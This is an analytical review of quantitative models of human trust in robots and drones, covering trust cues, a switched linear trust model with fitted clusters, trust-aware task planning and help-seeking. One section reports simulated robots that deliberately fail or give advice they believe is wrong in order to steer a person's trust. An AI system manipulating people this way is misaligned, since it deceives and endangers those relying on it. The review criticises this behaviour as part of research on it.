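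Okamura and Yamada had assumed that the drone would do better than people in good weather and worse in the storm. The results support this, since manual inspections were right about 81% of the time in good weather. But the researchers controlled the weather. A real drone's software would have to estimate both success rates, and its cues would be wrong whenever it misjudged which was higher. Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating the machine's reliability from models of its sensors and algorithms, and the person's from practice runs.

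Some of the reliance that the software counted as overtrust may also have been sensible. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the move to the next checkpoint 10. At that pace, inspecting everything by hand would take 550 seconds, so a participant who wanted to finish could inspect at most 14 checkpoints by hand. She might therefore use the drone to save time even if she knew how poorly it performed. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people have reasons other than accuracy for using a machine. They propose multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor below 1 when someone would rather not do the task by hand, but they did not use this factor in the experiment.

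The most effective cue was also close to an instruction, so people may have followed it without changing their opinion of the drone. The experiment had no trust questionnaire to check this. It also tested only overtrust. A warning that makes people take over is useful in a storm, but they might keep working by hand after the weather clears, and the experiment did not continue past the storm.

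## Dividing trust and performance into regions with different responses

A response region is a range of trust and performance in which a supervisor's trust follows its own rule, whereas a trust band is a goal. A supervisor may pass through several regions in one search. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues released a model with six regions, fitted to the trust reports from their search task. They wanted the model to cover people whose trust is "quick to lose, slow to gain".

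The model grew out of earlier work by the same team. Williams, Chapman and Manzie (2024), in *An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction*, describe supervision as a loop in which the robots' performance changes trust, trust changes how the supervisor sets the robots' formation, and the formation changes performance. They remark that linear rules cannot describe asymmetric trust, but their own simulation uses a linear rule:

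$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.5\,(P - T)$$

Trust falls at the same rate when it is 0.3 above performance as it rises when it is 0.3 below. The simulation had no human participants. It started a simulated supervisor's trust at 0.01, 0.50 or 0.99, and trust settled at the same level in all three runs as long as the supervisor and the robots could exchange updates often enough.

The team, now joined by Daniel Little of the University of Melbourne's psychology school, then presented *Asymmetrical Trust Modeling for Human-Robot Swarm Interactions* at a conference in Melbourne in March 2025, according to the publication index rankdblp. That paper also treated supervision as a feedback loop but, unlike the October paper, did not use data to sort people into groups with similar trust responses.

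### Why one linear rule cannot be asymmetric

A linear rule with a single performance input has the form

$$T[k+1] = A\,T[k] + B\,P[k] + G$$

where $A$ is the carry-over (the share of present trust that lasts into the next step), $B$ is the gain and $G$ is a constant drift. Suppose that performance is either $+d$ or $-d$. Compared with a performance of zero, the first raises the next value of trust by $Bd$ and the second lowers it by $Bd$. After another $j$ steps, the remaining effect is $A^jBd$ in one direction or the other. Good and equally bad performance therefore have effects of the same size, which fade at the same speed, whatever the three coefficients are. Adjusting $B$ can make a supervisor more sensitive to failure only by making her equally more sensitive to success.

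Trust can still fall faster than it rises under such a rule, but because of the supervisor's current level of trust rather than how she weighs success and failure. For example, the invented values $A = 0.9$ and $G = 5$ pull trust towards 50. A supervisor at 80 loses 3 points in a neutral step. Good performance worth 2 points leaves her down by 1, while bad performance worth 2 points leaves her down by 5, so she seems to punish failure. A supervisor at 20 gains 3 points in a neutral step. The same two performances leave her up by 5 and up by 1, so she seems forgiving.

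A linear rule can weigh successes and failures differently if they enter it as separate inputs. Mangalindan and Srivastava give each kind of event in their grocery-shelf task its own coefficient. Failed pick-ups and human interruptions have negative coefficients, and a request for help by the robot can raise trust. In this kind of model, a failure can have a larger coefficient than a success. The 2024 remark about linear rules is therefore too broad, since it holds only when one number represents both good and bad performance. However, all the events share one carry-over, so the effects of failures and successes fade at the same speed. For them to fade at different speeds, the carry-over has to change as well.

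### The six regions

Williams and colleagues let all three coefficients change by using a *switched linear* model. The rule is linear at every step, but its coefficients depend on the region that trust and performance are in:

$$T[k+1] = A_\sigma T[k] + B_\sigma P[k] + G_\sigma w$$

Here $\sigma$ is the number of the region, and $w$ is an input for the environment, which they hold at 1. Performance $P$ is the recent rate of finds minus half the average rate, and the reference level $P^*$ is zero. At each step, the model first checks whether performance is below the reference level. It then checks whether trust is near the ceiling, in the middle or near the floor, and takes the coefficients from the matching row:

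| Region | Performance | Trust | Carry-over $A$ | Gain $B$ | Drift $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below $P^*$ | Above 99.9% | 0.99 | $\gamma\,(100-T)/0.1$ | 0 |
| 2 | Below $P^*$ | 0.1% to 99.9% | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\kappa$ |
| 3 | Below $P^*$ | Below 0.1% | 1.01 | $\gamma\,T/0.1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $P^*$ or above | Above 99.9% | 0.99 | $\delta\,(100-T)/0.1$ | 0 |
| 5 | $P^*$ or above | 0.1% to 99.9% | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $q$ |
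| 6 | $P^*$ or above | Below 0.1% | 1.01 | $\delta\,T/0.1$ | 0 |

Only six of the model's parameters come from data. Three of them ($\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$) describe the response to poor performance, and the other three ($\beta$, $\delta$ and $q$) describe the response to good performance. If each of the first three equals its counterpart, regions 2 and 5 merge into one linear rule. The symmetric supervisor is therefore a special case of the model, so we can in principle use the data to test whether a person responds symmetrically.

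If the two rules have different carry-overs or drifts, the response can jump when performance rises from just below zero to zero. A supervisor who cannot tell a recent rate slightly below half the average from one exactly at half is unlikely to react so differently to the two. This jump is a drawback of using two straight lines where a curve might fit better, but the lines give each coefficient a simple meaning.

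### The floor and the ceiling

The four outer regions keep trust between 0 and 100%. As trust nears 100%, the gain shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so performance has half its usual effect when trust is at 99.95% and none when it is at 100%. The carry-over of 0.99 also pushes trust down. Near 0%, the gain shrinks in the same way, and a carry-over of 1.01 pushes trust up.

Each outer region is only a tenth of a point wide. The volunteers' reports moved trust in steps of 5 points, so a recorded value would almost never fall inside an outer region except at exactly 0 or 100. The researchers could hardly test these regions with the data, and they chose the regions' width and carry-overs by hand. In practice the model has two regions, one for poor performance and one for good, and the outer regions only keep trust between 0 and 100.

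The model behaves oddly when trust is close to its maximum or minimum. If trust reaches 99.95%, the carry-over of 0.99 drops it to about 98.95% in the next step, a fall ten times the width of the top region. In the model for all volunteers together, trust would then keep climbing to the maximum and dropping again for as long as the robots did well. Near zero, the 1% change is far smaller because it is 1% of a very small number. At exactly zero, all three terms in the equation are zero, so a supervisor who started there would never gain any trust, however many survivors the robots found.

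The tables of fitted coefficients also assign the ceiling's formula to region 3 and the floor's formula to region 4. As printed, the formulas would multiply the gain in those regions by about a thousand instead of reducing it. This is probably a misprint, because the model's definition has both formulas in the right place.

### Fitting the model

The 51 unpaid volunteers each did a one-minute practice and then two full sessions of the search. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to the first session and tested it on the second. This is a stricter test than Gao and Lee used, because they fitted and tested their model on the same data.

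The researchers recorded finds and slider movements by *event-triggered sampling*, which takes a new reading only when a value has changed enough since the last one. If $Y$ is the current value and $e$ is the change since the last reading, their condition for a new reading is

$$Y^2 + \frac{e^2}{100} \le 1000\,e^2$$

which means that $e$ must be at least about 3.2% of $Y$. With the ring at its default radius of 5.5 km, the supervisor has to move the slider by about 170 m before the change registers. Every find registers, because even the thirtieth changes the share of survivors found by 3.3%. The method suits supervision, in which neither side has much to communicate for long stretches.

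To fit the model, the researchers separated the steps with poor performance from those with good performance. For each set, they chose the carry-over, gain and drift that minimised the squared difference between the next recorded trust value and the equation's prediction. They capped the carry-over in the two middle regions at 1 because a higher value could make trust diverge on its own.

Counting the memory window, a model for one person has seven values to fit, all from a single session. That is a lot to estimate from the reports, because volunteers only had to report every 45 seconds. Ten minutes of searching might produce as few as 13 reports, some of them "no change". The paper gives no margins of error for the coefficients, so it is hard to know how much they would change if the same person repeated the session.

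The researchers checked whether the next value of trust depends on the last two values or only the latest. Using two values hardly changed the predictions for any volunteer. The two-value model splits the response into two parts. One loses at least 90% of its remaining effect at every step, so it is almost gone after two steps. The other keeps between 90% and 100% at every step and behaves much like the simpler model, so the researchers were right to drop the extra terms.

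A second equation predicts where the supervisor will set the slider from her present trust:

$$Y^c[k] = C_\sigma T[k] + H_\sigma w$$

It uses the same regions, so a given level of trust may lead to one setting when the robots do badly and another when they do well. But the paper doesn't report the fitted values of $C$ and $H$ or how well they predict the slider setting. The published results describe how trust changes but don't show whether the modelled trust would predict an intervention.

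The researchers combined all the volunteers' data and got a gain of 13.6 for poor performance and 11.1 for good performance. Poor performance therefore moved trust 23% more than equally good performance did. This modest asymmetry is consistent with the Beta model's failure weights for the experiment by Naderi and colleagues, though the weights in the two models differ slightly in meaning. Because trust drifts upward in both regions, slightly poor performance may not lower it at all.

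### Three clusters of supervisors

A population model may hide people who respond in opposite ways. To look for such people, Williams and colleagues plotted each volunteer as a point, with carry-over during poor performance on one axis and carry-over during good performance on the other. They grouped the points using *k-means clustering*, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres to make the total distance as small as it can. They tried two to ten clusters, each with 1,000 different starts, and chose three because with more, some clusters contained only one person. A larger study could well find more types.

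A person on the diagonal of the plot has the same carry-over in both regions. A lower carry-over during poor performance means that trust settles faster when the robots do badly, which the researchers interpret as "quick to lose, slow to gain". They call the cluster on that side of the diagonal *pessimistic*, the one on the other side *optimistic*, and the one that straddles the diagonal *ambivalent*.

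| Model | Share of people | Window | Carry-over (poor / good) | Gain (poor / good) | Drift (poor / good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | All | 30 s | 1.00 / 1.00 | 13.6 / 11.1 | 0.0232 / 0.0256 |
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 90 s | 0.998 / 0.997 | 24.2 / 8.88 | 0.220 / 0.258 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 120 s | 0.988 / 0.997 | −2.72 / −4.78 | 0.932 / 0.275 |
| Optimistic | About 8% | 90 s | 0.996 / 0.971 | 202 / 114 | 0.456 / 2.04 |

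The shares do not fit 51 people, since 30 people would be 58.8% and 31 would be 60.8%, but the reported share is 59.2%. Groups of 29, 16 and 4 out of 49 give 59.2%, 32.7% and 8.2%, which match the published figures apart from rounding. The clustering therefore seems to have left out two volunteers, and the paper does not explain why. If so, the optimistic cluster has only four people, far too few to establish a type of supervisor.

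The clustering used only the carry-overs, so people in the same cluster can have very different gains, and the gains do not always match the cluster names. The gain for poor performance is 1.77 times the gain for good performance in the optimistic cluster and 2.7 times in the ambivalent cluster. The ambivalent cluster is supposed to be balanced, but its gains are the most uneven of the three. Williams and colleagues treat this difference as a reason to use a switched model, and it is equally a reason to be careful with the names.

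### The pessimists' negative gains

In the pessimistic cluster, both gains are negative. Taken literally, this means that these 16 people trusted the robots more the worse the robots searched. Few supervisors can be like that, and the paper does not comment on the negative gains.

The gains are so small that their signs probably mean little. Suppose a step lasts one second, as the window lengths suggest, and the robots have so far found an average of 3.6 survivors per minute. $P$ is then +0.001 if they keep up that pace and −0.001 if they have found nobody within the window. The next table shows the effect of the gain in points of trust per minute, without the carry-over and the drift.

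| Cluster | Effect of $P = -0.001$ | Effect of $P = +0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Pessimistic | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Optimistic | −12.1 | +6.8 |

The pessimists' trust depends on whether performance is above or below the reference level, which determines the carry-over and drift, but hardly on how far above or below it is. When performance is just below the reference level, their trust moves towards 78 and closes 1.2% of the remaining distance every second. When performance is just above it, their trust moves towards 92 but closes only 0.3% of the remaining distance every second.

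"Quick to lose, slow to gain" describes this cluster only when trust is already high. In the model, a pessimist whose trust is 90 loses about 0.15 points in a second of slightly poor performance and gains only 0.005 in a second of slightly good performance. If her trust is 50, however, it rises by 0.33 points in the poor second and 0.13 in the good one, so she gains trust more than twice as fast when the robots are doing badly.

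Delayed reports could explain part of this. If a supervisor loses trust during a lull but presses the button only after the robots have started finding people again, the fit will pair the drop in trust with good performance. Trust may also have changed during the session for reasons unrelated to the finds. The equation can account for such changes only through the carry-over and the drift, and the clusters depend on the carry-over.

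### Long-run trust and rounding

The levels of 78 and 92 come from asking where trust stops changing. If $T[k+1] = T[k] = T$ and performance is practically at the reference level of zero, then

$$T = A\,T + G \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{G}{1-A}$$

Most of the fitted carry-overs are so close to 1 that the denominator is only a few thousandths. The published values have three significant figures, so a carry-over printed as 0.998 could be anything from 0.9975 to 0.9985, and the denominator could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025. The next table gives the long-run level for each cluster and the range consistent with the rounding of $A$.

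| Cluster | Performance | $G/(1-A)$ | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | Just below $P^*$ | 110 | 88–147 |
| Ambivalent | Just above $P^*$ | 86 | 74–103 |
| Pessimistic | Just below $P^*$ | 78 | 75–81 |
| Pessimistic | Just above $P^*$ | 92 | 79–110 |
| Optimistic | Just below $P^*$ | 114 | 101–130 |
| Optimistic | Just above $P^*$ | 70 | 69–72 |

A level above 100 means that trust would rise until it hit the ceiling. The ambivalent cluster's two ranges overlap, so the published figures do not show whether slightly poor performance leads to more trust in the long run than slightly good performance. The figures for the optimists are more precise, but oddly imply that the optimists' trust would rise to the ceiling if performance stayed just below the reference level and settle at about 70 if it stayed just above. Larger differences in performance reverse this order, because the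 optimists' gains are large. Their trust would settle at about 64 with $P$ at −0.001 and at about 74 with $P$ at +0.001.

In the population model, the carry-over of 1.00 could be rounded from 0.9995, which would give a long-run trust level of 46 for poor performance. If the carry-over is exactly 1, there is no long-run level, and trust drifts upwards until it reaches the ceiling.

Rounding the coefficients also matters in a single step. For an ambivalent supervisor with a trust of 70, an error of 0.0005 in the carry-over changes the next value by 0.035 points. Performance of −0.001 changes it by only 0.024 points. Anyone simulating this supervisor from the printed coefficients would therefore introduce an error larger than the effect they want to study. The researchers presumably used unrounded values for their own predictions, so the rounding does not affect their test results.

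### Whose model predicts best

Williams and colleagues calculated the mean squared error of each person's predicted trust in the second session. They then compared the largest error under each kind of model, which is the error for the person it predicted worst. This error was highest for the population model. It was lower for the individual models, as one would expect if people differ, and for all three cluster models. The pessimistic and optimistic cluster models also had lower maximum errors than the individual models.

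A model for a group could predict a person better than a model made for her alone, which Williams and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Some volunteers responded differently in the two sessions, so an individual model had fit quirks of the first session that did not return in the second. For example, if a supervisor happens to report a loss of trust just after two of the finds, her own model may predict that finds lower her trust. In a cluster with 15 other people, those two reports would have little effect on the model.

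Overfitting is a plausible explanation, given how few reports each session contains. But the comparison also favours the small clusters because the maximum error for the individual models covers all 49 people, while the maximum for a cluster model presumably covers only that cluster's members (16 pessimists or four optimists). A large error is less likely to turn up in a smaller group. If the person with the largest error belongs to the ambivalent cluster, which holds 59% of the people, the other two clusters will have lower maximums even if their models predict no better than the individual ones.

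Williams and colleagues do not list the ambivalent cluster among those that outperformed the individual models. Since the three clusters together include everyone, the largest error with cluster models was apparently no lower than with individual models. All three clusters did have a lower maximum error than the population model. An average error, or a person-by-person comparison of the models, would have been more informative than the maximum.

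Williams and colleagues suggest using cluster models for new supervisors if classifying a person is easier than fitting a full model to her. In their study it was not, because they had to fit each person's own model before assigning her to a cluster. A robot team with a new supervisor would need a shortcut, such as a short questionnaire or a few early trust reports. The questionnaire could ask about expectations of automation, which were low among Bhat and colleagues' disbelievers, but nobody has shown that the answers predict Williams and colleagues' clusters.

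The clusters would also have to be stable. The volunteers did two sessions, so the researchers could have fitted the second one separately and checked whether the same people were classed as pessimists. They report no such check, and their own explanation for the overfitting gives some reason to doubt that the clusters are stable, because people who respond differently from one session to the next may also change cluster. Even if everyone's trust responded symmetrically, random errors in the carry-overs would scatter points on both sides of the diagonal, and k-means would still divide them into three groups.

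The paper also does not compare the switched model with a single linear rule, although its opening question is whether a nonlinear model would improve trust predictions. The individual, cluster and population models all switch at the reference level. An unswitched rule for each person would have three coefficients instead of six. With so few reports per session, it might well have predicted the second session better, and the existing data are enough to check this.

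## What starts trust building up

Trust build-up is a sustained rise in trust over several interactions. It may start because the robots' performance crosses a certain level, because the supervisor learns that they are performing well, or because the robots choose actions that give her a reason to trust them. These do not always happen together. For example, robots can work well for ten minutes before the supervisor hears about it, or be capable of a job that she never lets them try.

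### The performance at which trust stops falling

In the response-region model, the obvious place for build-up to start is the reference level $P^*$. But trust can start rising before performance gets there. In the population model that Williams and colleagues fitted to all their volunteers, the rule for poor performance has a gain of 13.6, a drift of 0.0232 and a carry-over of 1.00. If the carry-over is exactly 1, the change in trust in one step is

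$$\Delta T = 13.6\,P + 0.0232$$

and trust stops falling where this equals zero:

$$P = -\frac{0.0232}{13.6} \approx -0.0017$$

The break-even point, −0.0017, is slightly below the reference level of zero. Between these two values, trust rises even though the robots are performing poorly by the model's standard. At zero and above, trust always rises because the gain and the drift are both positive.

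A performance of −0.0017 is very poor. If a step again lasts one second and the robots have found nobody in the last 30 seconds, $P$ is minus half their average rate. It therefore reaches −0.0017 only if they had been finding about six survivors a minute. At that pace they would find all 30 in five minutes. After five minutes, $P$ can no longer drop to −0.0017, because even finding all 30 survivors would give too low an average rate. Taken literally, the model implies that a supervisor who has watched for five minutes can never lose trust again, which is surely untrue of real supervisors.

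Trust starts building up because of the drift, which the model adds at every step however badly the robots are doing. If the robots find all 30 survivors at a steady pace over ten minutes, their performance adds about 5.6 points to trust and the drift adds 15.4, so nearly three quarters of the build-up doesn't depend on how well they search. The drift may reflect growing familiarity with the robots, a habit of reporting gains in trust more readily than losses, or a questionnaire that set the starting value too low. These explanations can't be distinguished from the fit. If the cause is familiarity, trust starts building up as soon as the supervisor starts work, without the robots having to reach any particular level of performance.

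The figure of −0.0017 also depends on a carry-over of exactly 1, but the printed 1.00 may come from rounding a slightly lower value. For a carry-over of $A$, the break-even point is

$$P = \frac{(1-A)\,T - 0.0232}{13.6}$$

which depends on present trust unless $A$ is 1. The next table shows how quickly it moves. "None" means that trust falls whenever performance is below the reference level.

| Carry-over | Trust of 30 | Trust of 50 | Trust of 80 |
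|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 | −0.0017 | −0.0017 | −0.0017 |
| 0.9998 | −0.0013 | −0.0010 | −0.0005 |
| 0.9995 | −0.0006 | None | None |

All three carry-overs would round to 1.00 in print. The calculation therefore illustrates how drift can move the break-even point away from the reference level, but it does not measure where real supervisors stop losing trust. In the pessimistic cluster, the negative gains reverse the effect of performance, so a pessimist with a trust of 90 would stop losing trust only if the robots got much worse, with $P$ at about −0.054.

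In the 2024 simulation by Williams and colleagues, trust starts to rise whenever performance is higher than current trust, rather than at a fixed level of performance.

### Trust that lags behind performance

Unrein and colleagues propose a hysteresis model, in which trust lags behind met or missed expectations. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 21 °C, the heating may be on or off at 20 °C, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last.

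In an invented example for the search task, the supervisor expects the robots to find three survivors per step. Her trust starts rising only when they find four or more, and it keeps rising until they find two or fewer. When they find exactly three, her trust may be rising or falling. The example has two break-even levels instead of one, so robots that have disappointed her must do better than she expects before her trust starts to recover.

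Gao and Lee's threshold has a similar effect on reliance, because the operator's switching lags behind her trust. A researcher who sees only interventions could not easily tell whether a supervisor's trust changed late or she was late to act on the change. Occasional trust reports have the same problem, since a report might come late even if trust had changed at once. In a better test, researchers would slowly raise the robots' success rate and then lower it again, asking supervisors often about their trust. If there is hysteresis, trust at a given success rate should be lower while the rate is rising than while it is falling.

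### News of the robots' performance

A supervisor can respond to a find only after she hears about it. Williams and colleagues modeled this delay in their 2024 simulation with event-triggered updates, the method they later used to record the volunteers' searches. The robots send a new report only if the change since the last report exceeds a threshold and a minimum time has passed. The supervisor's instructions to the robots go through a similar filter.

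The threshold is a share of the signal's present size. Calculated from the simulation's settings, that share is about 32% for the robots' reports, ten times the 3.2% in the later experiment with volunteers. If the search robots applied a 32% threshold to the number of survivors they had found, they would report finds 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 and 27, and the supervisor would never hear about the last three. If they found one person a minute, she would wait nine minutes between the last two reports.

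In those nine minutes, the robots do what should build her trust, but she has no evidence of it. If she takes silence as failure, her trust may even fall. She then learns of nine finds at once from the next report. This could restore the trust she lost if the rule has equal gains for good and bad performance, but it may not if the gain for bad performance is larger.

Williams and colleagues did not test this delay, which follows from how the threshold works, but they did vary the minimum time between updates. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 second changed only how fast simulated trust settled, but at 20 seconds trust and performance no longer reached the same level. Delayed updates can therefore change the level at which trust settles as well as how fast it settles, at least in a loop where the supervisor's trust determines how widely the robots spread out.

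Another drawback of reports based on the number of survivors found is that this number can only go up, so every report is good news and a failing search produces no reports. The supervisor cannot tell whether the robots have found nobody or too few people to trigger a report. A regular message saying that the search is continuing with nothing new would help, but it would take some of the attention that event-triggered updates are meant to save. It is also unclear how much attention those updates would save a real supervisor. In the simulation, the supervisor gave instructions less often as trust settled, but the robots kept sending reports because they were always moving.

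### Starting with tasks that carry little risk

News cannot build trust if the supervisor never lets the robot act. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied this problem with a robot arm that clears a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. An intervention always earns nothing, and the other rewards depend on the object:

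| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |

The researchers first had 222 people online answer Muir's trust questionnaire after every object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When people intervened, trust stayed the same or fell slightly. A person who stops the robot because she doubts it can therefore keep doubting it, since she doesn't see whether it would have succeeded.

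Bottles offer a way out because dropping one costs nothing. Chen and colleagues assume that the chance of letting the robot work follows an S-shaped curve in the expected reward. If $b$ is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, the expected reward for the glass is

$$3b - 9(1-b) = 12b - 9$$

which is positive only if she thinks the robot has more than a 75% chance. For a bottle it is simply $b$, which is never negative. In the next table, three invented beliefs go through the formula to give the chance that she lets the robot continue.

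| Belief that the robot will succeed | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

If her belief in the robot rises from 60% to 90%, she is barely more likely to let it move the bottles but six times as likely to let it move the glass. The robot should therefore move the bottles first to build trust, and the glass later. The formula is only a rough description, since it also predicts that people will stop the robot from moving a harmless bottle about a third of the time.

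Chen and colleagues gave the robot a planner that works this out by itself. The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when something important is hidden, in this case trust. The robot assigns a probability to each of seven trust levels, updates these probabilities after each outcome, and picks the order of objects with the highest expected total reward. The researchers compared it with a "myopic" robot that ignores trust and starts with the most valuable object, the glass.

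In the online experiment, 201 participants watched videos of the robot, and another 20 people worked with a real one. The robot never failed in either experiment. With the trust-aware planner, the robot took the bottles first and the glass last, and the teams scored significantly more points. People intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often with the real robot. Interventions on the can were 54% lower online and fell to zero with the real robot.

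Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes, which raised trust more than late ones. Some people let the myopic robot take the glass straight away, and the resulting gain in trust made up for the larger number of interventions. The planner's advantage therefore seems to come from when it asked people to take the large risk.

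The experiments also give little evidence on whether the robot needs to estimate trust. A robot that always took the bottles first would have followed much the same order, and Chen and colleagues did not test one. Their data give weak support for including trust in the model of people's choices. Adding it improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.40 to −153.37, but required at least three more coefficients, so there is practically no improvement on the Akaike criterion. A planner that tracks trust would be more useful if people's starting trust varied a lot, because the robot could take the glass early with someone who already trusted it.

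The best order also depends on whether the robot can do the job. When the researchers gave their simulated robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, its best plan was to reach for the glass first. Trust is lowest at the start, so the person is most likely to step in and save the glass then.

A team of search robots could use the same approach by starting with a small, easy area before asking to search the whole region unsupervised. The supervisor would need to see how well they did there, and doing well in an easy area is only limited evidence that they would do well in a hard one.

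### Asking for help and giving assurances

Robots can also build trust by asking for help when a task may be too hard for them. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used a grocery-shelf task in which the robot either tries to collect an item or asks the supervisor to do it by remote control. The paper's estimates suggest that asking for help can raise trust when an obstacle is in the way.

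The researchers inferred trust from supervisors' behavior, assuming that each supervisor is in a hidden state of high or low trust that affects how often she interrupts the robot. They labelled the robot's request for help as a "reliable" experience if the item was obstructed and as a "faulty" one if it was not. The model also has the robot's action and the item's difficulty as separate inputs, so the effect of a request on an obstructed item is still estimated from the data rather than being fixed by the label.

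The data mainly show how people acted afterwards. If a supervisor interrupts less after such a request, she may think the robot's arm is more capable. Or she may have learned that the robot will ask for help when it is in trouble, so she no longer needs to watch for trouble herself. That would be a good reason to trust the robot even if it never gets better at picking up items. Mangalindan and colleagues report that their estimates agree with what people said about their trust, which makes it less likely that the hidden state is only a label for behaviour.

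A request earns the team 1 point. The other rewards are the same as in Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment, where letting the robot try for an obstructed item earned 1.25 points on average. If the supervisor never interrupts, a request therefore earns 0.25 points less than an attempt on average, and the robot should try. If the supervisor interrupts 30% of the time, the attempt is worth only 0.7 × 1.25 ≈ 0.88 points, and asking is better even before counting any gain in trust. In a second experiment, a planner that took trust into account performed better than the best policy that ignored it.

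Verbal assurances, such as a robot telling its supervisor that it can handle the next task, are easier to use because she doesn't have to do anything, but there is less evidence that they work. In the experiment by Naderi and colleagues, the robot's spoken confirmations came together with a happy face and a successful job, so the effect of the words alone is unknown. Explanations may be more useful than bare assurances. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a robot's explanations improved both trust and team performance.

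An assurance can also backfire by raising expectations. Under the one-line rule with a gain of 4, if a supervisor expects three survivors and the robots find four, her trust rises by 4 points. If the robots had promised her five, her trust falls by 4 points instead. A promise might still help if it persuades her to let the robots start, since they cannot earn trust if she never allows them to work. But the added trust will last only if they can keep the promise.

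### Planners that manipulate trust

A robot that plans around trust may also learn to manipulate it. In their simulation of the robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass, Chen and colleagues allowed it to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot then tried the can first to see whether the person would stop it. If she did not, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately dropped the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass.

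Chen and colleagues regard this deliberate failure as calibration, and it does prevent broken glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the plan scored −1.36 on average, better than the −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximise trust. This is a good argument against making trust the goal. But deliberate failure corrects one false belief by creating another, because the person now thinks the robot can't lift a bottle. Their robot arm couldn't speak, but a robot that could would do better to warn the person that it will probably drop the glass.

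Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a more troubling strategy, also in simulation. A robot scans a series of sites for threats and recommends whether its human teammate should put on heavy protective gear before going in. The researchers compared two models of what people do when they distrust the robot. In the *disuse* model they ignore it and use their own judgement, and in the *reverse psychology* model they do the opposite of what it recommends.

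Under reverse psychology, the robot gains by giving advice it believes is wrong. Suppose the chance that the person follows its advice equals her trust, her trust is 20%, and the robot is almost certain of a threat. If it recommends the gear, she wears it 20% of the time. If it recommends going in without the gear, she wears it 80% of the time. When the threat turns up, the bad advice counts as a failure and lowers her trust further, which makes wrong advice even more effective at the next site. The robot can steer her as reliably at 5% trust as at 95%, so it has no reason to win her trust back.

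Guo and colleagues respond by changing what the robot tries to maximise. Their trust-seeking reward is

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{trust gained})$$

where $R_m$ is the reward for the task, and the last factor is 1 if the robot's action raises trust and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\lambda$ shrinks as the mission goes on. The robot therefore has a reason to give good advice early, and it can concentrate on the task once the person trusts it. In the simulations, this helped to establish trust without costing the team much performance.

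The danger may be smaller than the simulation suggests, because it depends on people reliably doing the opposite of what they are told. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes do this with one another. But a supervisor who distrusts her search robots seems more likely to steer them herself, and then the robots would gain nothing by giving bad advice.

The trust-seeking reward is also only a partial answer. It rewards any gain in trust, even an undeserved one, so it would encourage the clumsy robot to seek more trust from someone who already trusts it too much with the glass. A shrinking bonus limits this problem but does not remove it. Forbidding the robot to fail on purpose or give advice it believes is wrong would address the deception directly. The robot could still take the bottles first or ask for help, and both should work even if the supervisor knows why the robot is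 doing it.

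## What the models miss when the task environment changes

A robot that plans around its supervisor's trust needs a trust model that still works when the task environment changes. Most trust models assume that task difficulty, the surroundings and the link between performance and trust stay fixed while the model is in use. This assumption is easy to overlook because it usually appears as a constant in the model.

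### Where the assumption comes in

The response-region model has an environmental input, $w$, which Williams and colleagues hold at 1, so it leaves the drift unchanged. Representing fog by $w = 2$ would double the population model's drift during poor performance from 1.4 to 2.8 points of trust per minute, so the model would predict that supervisors come to trust the robots faster in fog. With $w = 0.5$, it would predict that their trust grows more slowly. The data do not show which value is right, because every volunteer searched with the same $w$.

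The equation also adds the effect of $w$ separately from the effect of performance, so even with good data on fog, $w$ could only raise or lower trust by the same amount after every result. For the model to represent a supervisor who is more forgiving of failures in fog, $w$ would have to change the gain or the reference level.

The coefficients are fixed too. Williams and colleagues tested them on a search that followed the first after a 30-second rest, with the same number of survivors in a region of the same size. This fairly tests whether the model can predict another such search, but not whether it would work in a forest or after a month of practice. Wang and colleagues' workload formula has a similar limit, since it describes difficulty by a single number, $\beta$, which would need a new value if the team moved from open ground into forest.

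Robots can also be too stable. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulates five people and five robots working together for about 33 hours. In an agent-based simulation, each simulated person or robot follows its own simple rules, and the researcher watches what happens to the group. Each robot's reliability stays the same throughout a run. Kalluri highlights a surprising result, which is that the least reliable robots ended up with the most trust and the most reliable ones with the least. But the scenarios also started at different levels of trust:

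| Scenario | Robot reliability | Initial trust | Final trust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

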